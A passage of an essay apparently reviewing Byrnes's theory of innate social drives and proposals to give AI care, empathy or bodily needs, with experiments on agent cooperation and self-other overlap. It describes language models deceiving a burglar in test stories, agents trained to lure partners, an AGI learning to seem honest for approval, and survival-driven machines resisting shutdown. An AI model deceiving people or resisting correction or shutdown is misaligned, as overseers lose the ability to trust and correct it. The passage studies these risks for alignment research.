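3. Your concepts of feelings are no longer tied to your own heartbeat, so they settle into whatever fits best with the rest of what you are thinking about. This is Zoe, and the concept of stress becomes active.
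4. The predictor responds as it would if you were stressed yourself.
5. Because the person signal is on, the Steering Subsystem treats this response as information about somebody else.

The predictor must not learn during this moment. If it did, the mismatch between the active concept of stress and your own calm body would count as an error, and the predictor would gradually stop responding to other people's stress.

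You may also have your own feelings about the meeting. In Byrnes's example, Zoe is a tyrannical boss, and talking to her is usually stressful. A separate predictor, which works from what you see, learns this and makes you tense as she approaches. The Steering Subsystem can therefore receive information about both how Zoe seems to feel and how you feel about her at the same time.

Byrnes calls step 4 a transient empathetic simulation, though he thinks even this name may be too grand. The thought of Zoe only has to bring the concept of stress to mind. You do not have to imagine being her or share her mood. The mechanism applies only to feelings. If you imagine that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the hypothalamus cannot use this, because it has no representation of a saxophone. If Byrnes is right, no innate social drive can respond directly to what another person sees or believes. This is one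 of the few things his hypothesis rules out, so a clear example of such a drive would count against it.

Another reader doubted that the thought "she's happy" has enough in common with one's own happiness for this to work, and suggested that people have an innate ability to read faces instead. Byrnes compared feelings to juggling. "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" are different thoughts, but they share the concept of juggling, or we could not use the same word for both. He also pointed out that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, which would be unlikely if those intuitions depended mainly on seeing faces. This argument seems strong against a theory based on faces alone, but it is weaker against one that also includes innate responses to laughter, crying and tone of voice.

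Byrnes becomes less confident as his account goes on. He describes the general picture of the brain, the detectors and the short-term predictors as "rock-solid" in his mind. He feels "pretty good" about his ideas on the control of attention and the reading of feelings, which were fairly new when he wrote. The particular drives he builds from them, including compassion and the wish for approval, are much more speculative, and he calls them "oversimplified at best".

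### Turning someone's feelings into a reward

Once the Steering Subsystem has an estimate of how another person feels, it could respond in many ways. Byrnes proposes a "compassion/spite circuit", which uses two more quantities.

Two quantities affect how you react to another person's feelings. The first is where you place her on a scale from friend to enemy. Her pleasure is rewarding to you if she is a friend and unpleasant if she is an enemy. The second is your arousal when you notice who she is, which reflects how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes feels equally warm towards his neighbour and his boss, but reacts more strongly to the boss's moods because the boss matters more to his life.

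A simple way to write this down is

reward = friend or enemy × arousal × feeling attributed to the person

Byrnes gives no numbers, so the ones below only illustrate the hypothesis. Suppose the woman who wanted to open a restaurant has now opened it. She hears that her waiter, her main investor and the owner of a rival restaurant have each had bad news, and she assumes they all feel equally miserable, at −5 on a scale from −10 to +10.

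| Person | Friend (+) or enemy (−) | Arousal | Feeling attributed | Reward to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiter | +0.8 | 0.5 | −5 | −2 |
| Investor | +0.8 | 1.5 | −5 | −6 |
| Rival | −0.6 | 1.5 | −5 | +4.5 |

She is sorry for the waiter, upset about the investor and rather pleased about the rival. The real relationship is probably not simple multiplication. Byrnes thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself, which is what people mean when they say they feel overwhelmed.

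The formula also helps explain how sympathy can fail. *Social drives 1* lists five ways. The owner may not think about the waiter at all. She may notice his uniform and his trays without registering him as a person, so the person signal stays off. She may see him as an enemy, which reverses the sign, or as unimportant, which makes the arousal small. Or she may believe that he is fine when he isn't, because the circuit responds to how he seems to feel.

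These failures are sometimes motivated. Another person's suffering is unpleasant to a sympathetic observer, who can stop the feeling by helping or by finding a way to avoid it. Looking away is often easier than helping, and people can also persuade themselves that the sufferer deserves it or is not really suffering. Byrnes says the interesting puzzle is why anyone ever pays attention to a suffering friend. He thinks part of the answer is anxiety, which can force people to attend to things they would rather ignore. Another part is that people like to think of themselves as compassionate because others admire compassion. If so, sympathy depends to some extent on the wish for approval.

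### Why the same circuit makes people want approval

Byrnes proposes that the wish for approval doesn't need a circuit of its own. The owner wants the investor to be pleased *with her*, and nothing in the formula refers to her, so detecting that the investor is pleased isn't enough. But the circuit already tends to fire most strongly when the other person is thinking about you.

Eye contact is his main example. He believes the brainstem has an innate detector for it and that eye contact causes a burst of arousal. You may hear someone's voice or notice her walk when she has no idea you exist, but if she is looking into your eyes, she is almost certainly thinking about you. The same is true when someone turns to face you, or comes up to you and says "hey".

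Suppose the investor looks up from her soup, catches the owner's eye and smiles. The owner thinks the investor feels +4, and the eye contact raises the owner's arousal from 1.5 to 2, so the reward is 0.8 × 2 × 4 = +6.4. In Byrnes's terms, a desire is a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good in itself. Here, the active concept is something like "she's impressed with me". After many such moments, the owner will want to impress people more than she wants them to be happy in general.

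A reader asked how a brainstem that does not understand words could know that Zoe's "hey" was meant for you. Byrnes replied that the question is backwards, because certain sounds and movements have always caught people's attention and Zoe has learned which ones work. If you do not react, she will say it louder, wave or poke you. Your name works because one of your predictors has learned that it is worth turning round for.

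The circuit can therefore produce four kinds of reward, depending on whether the other person is a friend and whether she is thinking about you:

| | Not thinking about you | Thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | *Sympathy Reward*: you want her to be happy | *Approval Reward*: you want her to like and admire you |
| **Enemy** | *Schadenfreude Reward*: you want her to suffer | *Provocation Reward*: you want to pick a fight with her |

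Provocation Reward is the least familiar of these, but it is calculated the same way. If the rival glares at the owner (−4) and she regards him as an enemy (−0.6), then at an arousal of 2 his anger gives her a reward of +4.8. The four names describe different kinds of situations in which the same circuit fires. Byrnes finds it elegant that one circuit might explain so much, but says there could equally well have been two, three or seven.

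In Byrnes's experience, compassion and the wish for approval vary fairly independently from person to person, which is surprising if both come from the same circuit. He suggests that the difference depends on when the circuit fires. If a girl barely reacts to a voice across the room but does react when someone looks her in the eye, the circuit will fire mostly when people are thinking about her, and she will grow up wanting approval more than she wants others to be happy. He thinks that many autistic people react strongly to people at a distance but avoid eye contact because they find it overwhelming, so they end up with fairly typical compassion and a weaker wish for approval.

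This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since it now allows for people who are high in both traits, only one, or neither. Byrnes does predict from it that people with temperamentally low arousal, such as extraverts and thrill-seekers, care more about status relative to compassion. But he says he has not checked this and does not consider it a strong prediction.

He used to think that we want people's approval in proportion to how much we admire them, but now thinks that it depends on how much seems to be at stake when we deal with them. His nine-year-old son craved his parents' praise but didn't care about impressing a four-year-old who idolised him. Both theories can explain this, since the boy presumably neither admired the younger child nor had much to gain or lose from him. A boss whom people only mildly like is a better test. Most people still care a good deal about what such a boss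 thinks of them, which supports the newer theory.

Byrnes thinks the four ingredients could also produce other drives. For example, a parallel circuit might detect fear or submission in another person and produce a reward, which would explain why some people enjoy being feared. As described, this circuit might misfire when you watch a friend submit to a bully who is also threatening you. To solve this problem, he suggests the circuit may switch off whenever you are afraid yourself, but he cites no evidence that the brain has such a mechanism.

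### Who counts as a friend

Byrnes explains the setting for friend or enemy less than any other part of the circuit, and leaves most of it to other innate circuits that he has not described. He suggests that your setting for a person shifts towards "friend" whenever you feel good, for any reason, while thinking about her. If you are hungry and she gives you something delicious, you will like her a little more. He expects this to be one factor among many.

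Other researchers had raised this problem before Byrnes proposed the circuit. One, building on his earlier work, argued that empathy has to include a judgement of how far it is appropriate to share the other person's feeling. If a friend opens the fridge and finds it empty, you are disappointed for her, but much less so if she ate everything in it last night. Byrnes replied that the genome must somehow contain a system for deciding between sadness and schadenfreude, and that he was confused about what it was.

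His later circuit places this decision in a specific part of the brain, but the fridge example is still a problem because the woman who emptied the fridge has not become an enemy. Either the setting changes from one situation to the next, or something besides friendship also affects how much sympathy we feel. Byrnes could accept either explanation, since he already thinks many circuits influence the setting, but he has not said how any of them would take into account whether she deserved her disappointment.

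Another reader suggested that the categories of friend and foe may not be innate. People, unlike falling rocks, are usually not indifferent to a child, so she can predict their behaviour much better if she sorts them into those who look after her and those who might hurt her. Ordinary learning could therefore produce the two categories. It would not explain why an enemy's suffering should be pleasant, so this suggestion explains only part of what Byrnes's setting explains.

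These doubts matter more for neuroscience than for AGI. Programmers who fixed the setting at "friend" for everyone, as Byrnes recommends, wouldn't need to know how the brain adjusts it. Neuroscientists would, because without an account of who counts as a friend, they can use the circuit to explain either sympathy or schadenfreude afterward but not to predict which will occur.

### A small test of grounding

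*The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* (Pickett, Nain and colleagues, 2024) solves a much simpler version of the symbol grounding problem in an artificial neural network. It begins with a beaver that people had raised indoors from infancy. The beaver had never seen a dam, but it built one out of household objects. Its genes must somehow have specified what to do with stackable things without specifying what they would look like.

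In their experiment, the innate concept was the word *fnord*, a nonsense word from a series of novels whose characters are born afraid of it. A network received about two million letters of English text from Wikipedia, each as a separate image. The images were handwritten letters in one version and photographs in a harder one, where a picture of an apple stood for *a* and a picture of a bed stood for *f*. The researchers also scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, so the network could not use any built-in knowledge of shapes. The images had no labels to show which letter each one stood for, or even whether two images stood for the same letter. The network then had to recognise *fnord* in images it had not been given before.

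The network's only innate knowledge was a table of how often each letter follows each other letter in English. For example, after a *t*, the next letter is *h* about 14 per cent of the time. The network looks at an image and gives a probability for each letter it might be, and the table turns these into a forecast for the next image:

P(next is *y*) = sum over all letters *x* of P(this is *x*) × P(*y* follows *x*)

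The network also makes a guess directly from the next image. Training pushes this guess and the forecast towards agreement. It also penalises the network when a forecast fits the other images just as well, so the network can't succeed by giving the same answer every time. Letter frequencies alone would not be enough, because they could not distinguish *h* from *l*, which are almost equally common in the text.

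This worked very well for handwriting. On a test in which half of the sequences were *fnord*, the network was right 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for photographs. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and networks that used only letter frequencies scored between 47 and 69 per cent. The method was about as accurate for 2,000 other words and random strings. The network identified 82 per cent of single handwritten letters, almost exactly the same as when the researchers trained it with the correct answers. For single letters in photographs, it managed only about 23 per cent, compared with 33 per cent when trained with the answers and 4 per cent by chance. It could still usually detect *fnord* in photographs because combining five weak guesses gives a fairly good one.

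The researchers had to help it in several ways. They told the detector how often *fnord* would occur in the test, and they took the letter table from the same encyclopedia as the training text. Training often got stuck in a bad solution, so they ran 64 copies and kept the best.

Pickett and colleagues hope that their result shows how a drive such as the wish for social acceptance could in principle be innate. It does show that a designer can specify a concept before a network has learned anything, and find it afterwards without labels. But the network only detects *fnord* and does not want or fear it. Byrnes's predictors also learn from a signal that innate detectors supply, whereas this method had no such signal and relied on advance knowledge of how the concepts relate to each other. If brains did something similar for social life, the genes would need a much larger table. For a vocabulary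 of 30,000 words, even a table of which word follows which would have nearly a billion entries.

### Writing the circuit into an AGI

To use Byrnes's circuit, a programmer would need an AGI with concepts of human feelings and a way for the reward function to recognise them. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* discusses three ways to do this.

The programmer could copy biology. The AGI would have states resembling human emotions and learn concepts of them, and predictors would label those concepts, as they are thought to do in the brain. Alternatively, the programmer could let the AGI watch many videos of people. It would form concepts of emotions because they help to predict what people do next, and the programmer would then use interpretability, the study of an AI's internal workings, to find and label those concepts. Finally, the programmer could try to write the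 concepts by hand. Byrnes thinks this hardly makes sense, because listing emotions is easy compared with specifying how each one relates to faces, voices and situations, which the AGI would have to learn anyway.

All three methods would benefit from a detailed model of human emotions and moods. Nobody has one, and Byrnes doesn't know how to get one soon. For now he leans towards interpretability, but he hasn't been able to solve one problem with it. Suppose the programmers have found the AGI's concept of distress and labelled it. If they keep correcting the label with new examples, the AGI will eventually meet situations, such as those that new technologies create, in which the source of the corrections no longer reflects what they meant by distress. If they stop, the AGI will continue to learn, and its concept may change until the label no longer fits. Byrnes finds both outcomes unacceptable.

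A reader had noticed a similar problem in Byrnes's account of geese. A gosling becomes attached to its mother between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and Byrnes suggested that the circuit responsible then stops learning. The reader asked how the gosling could still recognise her once its picture of the world had changed. Byrnes thought that such pictures might not change very much, and later pointed out that adults can still understand memories from decades ago. This is less reassuring for an AGI, which might learn far more than any person does in a lifetime. Copying biology might reduce the problem, because the AGI's own emotional states would keep correcting the labels.

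The AGI would also need detectors for people, which look comparatively easy to build because software that recognises faces and speech already exists. Human detectors seem to respond to some animals as well. Byrnes is inclined to tune the AGI's detectors to people only, and to rely on most people wanting animals to be treated well. He would also make it rewarding for the AGI to pay attention to people, so that the circuit can operate often.

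The AGI could then develop sympathy from videos, but Approval Reward would require live conversation. Suppose the programmers choose a man called Hugh, who values honesty, as the person whose approval counts. They still couldn't control what the AGI learns from him. Only some of the occasions when Hugh approves will involve honesty, but his approval is common to all of them, so the AGI may simply learn to make a good impression. Byrnes suspects that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because how the AGI comes across more directly affects what Hugh does next.

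He would keep the conversations anyway. The AGI is supposed to share what it discovers with real people, and he thinks wanting their approval has good effects, such as respect for democratic fairness, as well as bad ones. To make the AGI honest, he would rely more on its pleasure in understanding things. But he has not yet worked out whether this pleasure can grow into pride in telling the truth if the AGI has no human-like emotions of its own. If it can't, finding and labelling the AGI's concepts of *other people's* emotions would not be enough, and the programmers would have to copy more of the biology than he currently prefers.

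## Proposals to give machines care, empathy or bodily needs, and the experiments so far

Byrnes wants to copy several human drives but can't yet fully specify any of them. Other researchers propose focusing on one, such as a parent's care for a child, empathy, or a body's need to keep itself alive. A single drive should be easier to describe than a whole set. Researchers have already tested simple versions of some of these ideas in small artificial agents and in language models.

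The experiments are easy to over-interpret. A program can reward an agent only for something the program can measure, such as another agent's energy level. For a simple agent, rewarding the measurement may have the same effect as rewarding the other agent's welfare. But a cleverer agent might raise the measured level without helping the other agent, much as the boat in the racing game scored points without finishing the course.

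### A mother's care

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, made the best-known of these proposals in August 2025 at Ai4, a conference in Las Vegas. According to Sasha Rogelberg's report, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (2025), Hinton expects any clever enough agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control. This tendency is known as instrumental convergence. He wants developers to give such an agent "maternal instincts" and doesn't think people should try to dominate it. He argues that a baby's control over its mother is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

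He told the journalist Hejuan Zhao (2025) in December that he had held this view for only a few months. He also said that evolution had put enormous effort into maternal instincts, and that a mother cannot tolerate the sound of her baby crying. The drive might work by making the crying unpleasant to the mother until she does something about it, and an AI might react to signs of human distress in a similar way. But a mother can also escape the noise by shutting the nursery door, and a powerful AI would have many more ways to avoid signs of distress without helping the person.

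The example also uses the word "control" loosely, since a baby can get its mother out of bed at three in the morning but has no say in where the family lives. Hinton seems to accept this. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as wanting "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because people can fire an assistant but not their mother. In a Toronto talk covered by BetaKit (*AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*), he described an AI that would want people to be happy and to realise their "full but rather limited potential". People couldn't dismiss such a guardian, so they would have to be very sure of its instincts beforehand. Goertzel, by contrast, wants a compassionate AGI that also accepts correction.

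Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and longtime friend of Hinton's, dislikes the idea. She told CNN, in a report that ABC 17 News carried, that it was "the wrong way to frame it" and that no one should have to give up their dignity to a tool because it is powerful. She wants AI that preserves human agency, but her reply doesn't answer Hinton's question about what would restrain a machine much cleverer than people.

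*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026), drawing on the writers Stuart Russell and Brian Christian, also warns that powerful AI systems might spoil people, as some parents spoil their children, until people could do little for themselves. Care is also morally neutral, since members of a drug cartel care about their operation as much as the staff of Médecins Sans Frontières care about theirs. The designer of a caring machine would therefore have to specify whom it should care about and what it should want for them. A good mother wants her child to grow up and need her less. A superintelligent AI would likewise have to encourage people's independence, even though they would never become its equals.

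A clever AI could presumably rewrite its own code, so Hinton has to explain why it would keep the caring instinct. He argues that most caring AIs wouldn't want to lose it, because they wouldn't want us to die. This is a good argument, though a limited one. A mother who loves her child would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to it, because she could foresee what would happen to the child. But an AI with a slightly wrong version of care would defend that version just as firmly. Hinton also claims only that most caring AIs would keep the instinct. According to BetaKit, he expects the caring ones to protect people from rogue AIs.

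Some critics doubt that there is a maternal instinct to copy. Qubit's *Az AI keresztapja szerint anyai ösztönökkel kellene ellátnunk az AI-t* (2025), a Hungarian article, relays an objection from the technology magazine Futurism that mothers' experiences after birth vary a great deal, that many do not bond with the baby at once, and that research suggests they often learn the bond over time. Qubit also relays CNN's report that Hinton mentioned social pressure on mothers to look after their children. The objection counts against an instinct that simply switches on at birth. It counts less against the idea that innate drives make it easier for a parent to learn to love a child, though programmers would then have to supply suitable experience as well as a drive.

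Hinton has kept promoting the proposal without a technical plan. In Toronto he called it "the best I can do here, so far", and said he "optimistically" put the risk below 15 per cent that AI would cause human extinction in the next 30 years. In October 2026 he told *The Telegraph* that humanity would be "toast" unless AIs really cared about us, and he repeated the comparison with a mother at the Starmus festival in Tenerife the next day. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026), which reported both statements, adds that researchers have no reliable method for making a superintelligent system put human safety first.

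*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) tries to turn the idea into a neural network design. The machine learns to care, after which its own reward can no longer change this disposition. Its authors describe the disposition as an instinct in function only, so they don't need a real maternal instinct to copy. They take their main requirement from Hinton's remark that an AI must care about us more than itself. The machine may pursue its own goals, but however valuable these become, crossing what they call the care boundary should never be worthwhile.

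Giving care strict priority is different from adding it to the machine's other rewards. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for keeping somebody safe and can also get points by making money. If its programmers simply add the two, it will sacrifice the person when doing so earns 11 points. If care has strict priority, it will not sacrifice the person for any amount of money. However, almost everything a machine does carries a tiny risk to somebody, and a machine that avoided every such risk would do very little. The designers would have to decide how much risk is too much, and the machine would have to recognise that level of risk in situations they had not thought of.

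### Empathy and deference as fixed rules

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of LeCun's own idea, which is to hardwire an AI so that it can act only to complete the objectives people give it, subject to guardrails. TechSpot reports in *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"* that he considers two guardrails essential, submission to humans and empathy, and would add many simpler ones, such as not running people over. He compares all of them to the instincts or drives of animals and people.

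Guardrails are only loosely comparable to innate drives, because an innate drive shapes what an agent comes to want, whereas a guardrail limits what it may do, whatever it wants. If guardrails worked, they would have the great advantage that designers would not have to worry about whether the machine had the right upbringing. But a guardrail has to be right from the beginning. Engineers can build a machine that recognises a pedestrian, so they can at least attempt a rule against running people over. An empathy guardrail would need a measure of how well people are doing, and a machine that searches for the best permitted plan will tend to find plans that this measure wrongly permits.

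LeCun and Hinton also disagree about submission. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, Hinton thinks that trying to keep machines permanently subservient won't work. LeCun has been less worried about this for some time. In an earlier post quoted by Futurism, he said that evolution had hardwired people with drives for dominance or submission, and that political, business and military leaders often have staff cleverer than they are. He asked why leading cleverer machines should feel threatening. But human staff have careers, colleagues and consciences, and none of them is far cleverer than the rest of their organisation combined.

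His two main guardrails can also conflict. If an owner orders a machine to hurt somebody, submission requires it to obey and empathy requires it to refuse, so its designers would have to rank the two. A machine that put submission first would be as good or bad as its owner. If empathy came first, it would sometimes overrule people for their own good, somewhat like the mother in Hinton's proposal.

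### Empathy modelled on the brain

Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences wants to combine inner motivation with outside control. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), Zeng, Zhao and colleagues argue that human supervision will fail once AI is much more intelligent than its supervisors. They also think that training a language model on people's ratings changes its behaviour without giving it any understanding of good and evil.

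Like Hinton, they start with parents and offspring. Following the philosopher Patricia Churchland, they suggest that morality began with mammals caring for their young, and that evolution gradually extended this bond to mates, relatives and the wider group. Separation and exclusion make social mammals anxious, while approval, affection and company are rewarding. Their account therefore includes something like the wish for approval that Byrnes wants to keep, but as part of the background to empathy rather than a separate thing to program.

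Zeng and colleagues' design begins with a sense of self. The AI should perceive its own body, build up its own experience and recognise how its actions affect others. It should then develop theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, and affective empathy, which means sharing others' feelings as well as recognising them. Zeng and colleagues expect these abilities to lead to moral intuition, then to moral reasoning and altruistic behaviour. The step to altruistic behaviour is the least certain, since sharing someone's distress can also lead a person to look away.

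They are more cautious about theory of mind on its own, because an AI that understands people well can also deceive them well, so they want fixed limits and human oversight alongside empathy. They also recommend starting early, while AI is still weak enough to control. They argue that an AI that had once been weak would draw on that experience when it later dealt with weaker beings. Some people do this, but many who were once poor or powerless have had little sympathy for those who still are.

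Their goal differs from technical alignment as Byrnes defines it. They don't think a superintelligence would or should keep conventional human values unchanged, and they expect it to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. In their view, people and AI would revise their values together. Someone could accept their account of empathy but reject this part, since a designer might want an empathetic AI that keeps the values it was given.

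Zeng and colleagues cite two studies by members of their group as initial demonstrations of moral intuition. In these studies, agents used affective empathy, theory of mind and imagination of their own experiences to put others first when interests conflicted. The description is generous, because an agent that loses enough reward whenever another agent is in distress will also put the other agent first, even if it has no moral intuitions.

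### Bodily need as the source of concern

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed designing machines around their own survival. Homeostasis is a living body's regulation of conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within the limits that keep it alive. Damasio thinks feelings arise from this regulation. If he is right, a machine with nothing to lose may have no basis for caring about anything, so designers should start by giving it a body that it can fail to maintain.

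In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, applied the idea to empathy. They argued that a robot that could read feelings without sharing them would behave like a sociopath, and that a vulnerable body would help it share them. However, a machine that needs to stay alive has a direct reason to resist being switched off. This proposal would deliberately build in the wish to survive that Hinton wants maternal instincts to counteract.

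Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether agents with energy needs of their own would help each other. They took the idea from an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. In the simplest version, one agent (the Possessor) has food and the other (the Partner) can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low at every step. The Possessor can eat, which restores its own energy, or pass the food, which restores the Partner's. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

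The Possessor learns from changes in its *drive*, a number that is larger when its body is further from the desired state. Yoshida and Man set the drive at about 0.05 for high energy and 3.00 for low energy. The reward is proportional to the fall in drive. They then compared four conditions:

- **None**: the Possessor's reward depends only on its own energy.
- **Cognitive empathy**: it can also see the Partner's energy, but this doesn't affect its reward.
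- **Affective empathy**: it can't see the Partner's energy, but its drive becomes *own drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive*.
- **Full empathy**: it can see the Partner's energy, and the two drives are coupled in the same way.

Only the agents with coupled drives learned to share reliably. To see why, suppose the Possessor has high energy and the Partner has low energy. If the Possessor eats, nothing changes and it gets no reward. If it passes the food, it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry, which reduces its reward by 0.1 × 2.94 = 0.29 on average. Without coupling, this loss is the only effect on its reward. With coupling, the Partner's relief adds 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47, so passing the food gives a net reward of about 1.18. Looking one step ahead, any coupling weight above 0.1 would make the Possessor share.

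The result therefore follows almost directly from the set-up. Yoshida and Man show that, without coupling, it is always best for the Possessor to eat, so seeing the Partner's hunger could not by itself have made it share. The agents did have to learn how to help. In the affective condition, the Possessor couldn't tell when the Partner was hungry and kept passing it food anyway, while in the full condition it passed food mostly when the Partner needed it. If both are hungry, the formula makes the Possessor feed itself first, since its own relief counts for twice as much. This is sensible for two monkeys, but Hinton wants a mother to do the opposite.

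In a harder version, the Possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to the Partner at the other. In another, both agents moved freely around a field, and an accident sometimes left one unable to move until the other brought it food. Again, agents without coupled drives didn't learn to help. Selfish agents in the field had little incentive to rescue each other in return for being rescued later. Each had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and the agents discounted future rewards by 1 per cent a step, so a rescue 500 steps away was worth less than a hundredth of an immediate one. The experiment therefore shows little about whether more far-sighted selfish agents would cooperate.

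In these versions, the Possessor's reward function received the Partner's state directly from the simulation. An animal has to infer another's state, so Yoshida and Man added a second experiment. Each agent displayed an "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed network computed from its energy. The Possessor learned to infer its own energy from its own expressions, then applied what it had learned to the Partner's expressions. This is a small working version of how Byrnes thinks the brain reads other people's feelings.

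In the row of squares, the two agents survived together for an average of 2,147 steps with affective empathy and up to 2,812 with full empathy, compared with about 350 when the Possessor could only observe the Partner. When the researchers didn't train the part that reads expressions, the agents with coupled drives still survived for between 1,125 and 1,628 steps. Yoshida and Man had not expected this and do not know why it happened. The averages come from 20 runs and vary a lot, but the result suggests that an agent can sometimes help its partner even when it reads the partner's expressions quite badly.

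The method also depends on both agents having the same network for producing expressions, so an AGI without a human body could not learn what a human grimace means by studying its own face.

When the reward used the Partner's true energy, it measured the Partner's welfare exactly, because welfare in this world was that single number. When the reward used the Partner's expression, the measurement and the welfare were different, but the Possessor could not exploit the difference. None of its actions, of which there were at most five, could force a smile on the Partner or interfere with its own reading of the smile. The agents were small networks with 16 to 64 units in each main layer. The experiment shows that a reward tied to another's needs can produce useful help, but it could not test whether an agent would keep helping after finding an easier way to get the same reward.

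### An earlier experiment with fairness

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), by Edward Hughes and colleagues, tested a drive for fairness by giving learning agents an extra penalty for inequality. Some agents lost reward when they earned more than the others, which is a little like guilt, and some lost reward when they earned less, which is more like envy. The researchers compared them with agents that used A3C, a standard reinforcement learning method, without the penalty.

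The agents played games in which selfish behavior benefits an agent at first but eventually harms everyone. In one, somebody has to clean up waste for the group to prosper, but each agent gains more by leaving it to the others. In groups of five agents with guilt, two regularly cleaned up large amounts, and the group as a whole did well. Guilt worked best in games like this one, where agents have to contribute something, but only if enough of the group had it. Envy worked best where agents had to avoid taking too much from a shared supply. A few envious agents were enough, because they punished the ones who took more than their share.

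This raises doubts about Byrnes's plan to leave out spite and rely on sympathy to stop bullies. In these games, envy, a rather unpleasant drive, protected the group when only a few agents had it, while guilt in only a few agents did not. But the agents had no sympathy, laws or reputations, so the result doesn't show that envy is necessary.

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the extra penalty, its benefit disappeared. They concluded that the penalty helps largely because of its timing. An agent that leaves the waste for others is penalised at once, so it does not have to work out that its choice will make everyone poorer later. The penalty gave the agents an early warning of bad results, and they need not have cared about each other to respond to it. Because the penalty depended only on differences in earnings, a capable agent could also, in principle, avoid it by making everyone equally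 poor.

### Making a model treat others like itself

Language models already have concepts of people, so researchers can try to change how a model represents people without building an agent from scratch. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) drew inspiration for *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* from brain studies of empathy. People who have performed extreme acts of altruism show more similar activity in the anterior insula, a region involved in empathy, during their own distress and someone else's. People with psychopathic traits show less of this similarity when they see others in pain.

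The researchers tested three models on a story about a burglar called Bob. A house has a cheap object in one room and an expensive one in another, and only the model knows which is where. In the story, the model also wants to steal the expensive object. Bob asks where that object is, and the researchers counted the model as deceptive if it sent him to the wrong room.

For training, they wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in whom they were about. In one, the model intends to steal an object and has to recommend a room to itself. In the other, Bob intends to steal it and the model has to recommend a room to Bob. They ran the model on both, compared its internal activity at one layer and adjusted it to reduce

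loss = average of (activity for self − activity for Bob)²

The researchers never rewarded honest answers. The idea is that a model has no reason to mislead itself, so if it processes Bob's question more like its own, it should mislead Bob less.

| Model | Deceptive before training | When told to be honest | After training | After training, "Escape Room" | After training, "Treasure Hunt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
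| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 59.2% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 0% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 0% |

The last two columns come from new stories in which Bob competes with the model for a key or a treasure. Before training, all three models were deceptive almost every time in both stories. After training, the two larger models became honest in these stories too, but Mistral was almost as deceptive as before in the treasure hunt. The researchers also tested seven combinations of changes to Bob's name, the aim of the theft and the wording of the question. Deception across these fell to an average of 12 per cent for Mistral, 10 per cent for Gemma and under 1 per cent for CalmeRys.

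The effects were large for such a short procedure, and it did little damage to the models. On a general test of ability scored out of 10, Mistral stayed at about 7.3, while each of the larger models lost between 0.4 and 0.5 points. Carauleanu and colleagues also checked that the models could still tell themselves apart from Bob, by asking where Bob would think an object was. Mistral and Gemma were still always right, and CalmeRys was right 95 per cent of the time.

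The results are better supported than the explanation for them. For Gemma, the researchers first measured overlap in one type of layer and found no change, although the model had become much more honest. They then measured another type of layer and found that overlap had increased. Checking a second type is reasonable exploration, but the result is weaker evidence that overlap caused the honesty. Mistral's original deception is also hard to interpret. There were only two rooms, so a model choosing at random would mislead Bob half the time, and in some versions Mistral did so only about 40 per cent of the time.

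The test also doesn't measure concern for anybody. The honest answer helps a burglar find the valuables, and the homeowner's interests aren't part of the test. A model might have learned only to name the room with the expensive object whenever someone wants it. Treating others like oneself is also a weaker aim than treating them kindly, because a model that treated its own interests as unimportant could treat everyone else's the same way. Reducing the distinction between self and other too far might even prevent compassion, which, according to Byrnes, depends on knowing whether a feeling is one's own or someone else's.

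Training can also make models less honest. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) describes models trained narrowly towards narcissistic, psychopathic or Machiavellian traits. Their average score for deceptive lies was 1.44, compared with 1.03 for ordinary models, and the narcissistic ones scored highest at 1.62. In a separate study of people, lying on the same task was also most closely related to narcissism. These results are only weak evidence against the idea that a wish for admiration would make an AGI honest, because a model trained to behave like a narcissist doesn't necessarily have a drive for approval.

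Carauleanu and colleagues ran a second experiment with two simple agents, blue and red, in a space with a real goal and a fake one. Only blue knows which is which, and red follows it. The researchers first trained blue with a reward for luring red to the fake goal. They then continued training with the same reward but added a second loss, which reduced the difference between blue's internal activity when red was nearby and when it was not. Blue began to behave much like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive.

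This result looks impressive because the reward still favoured deception, but blue may have become honest by becoming indifferent to red, which is nearly the opposite of empathy. The added training pushed blue to respond in the same way whether or not red was there. An agent that ignores red will go straight to the real goal, and red will follow it there safely. The same doubt applies to the researchers' suggestion that overlap could help identify deceptive agents. Overlap separated their honest and deceptive agents perfectly when averaged over at least 500 episodes, but they did not test an agent that watched red closely in order to help it, which might also have shown low overlap.

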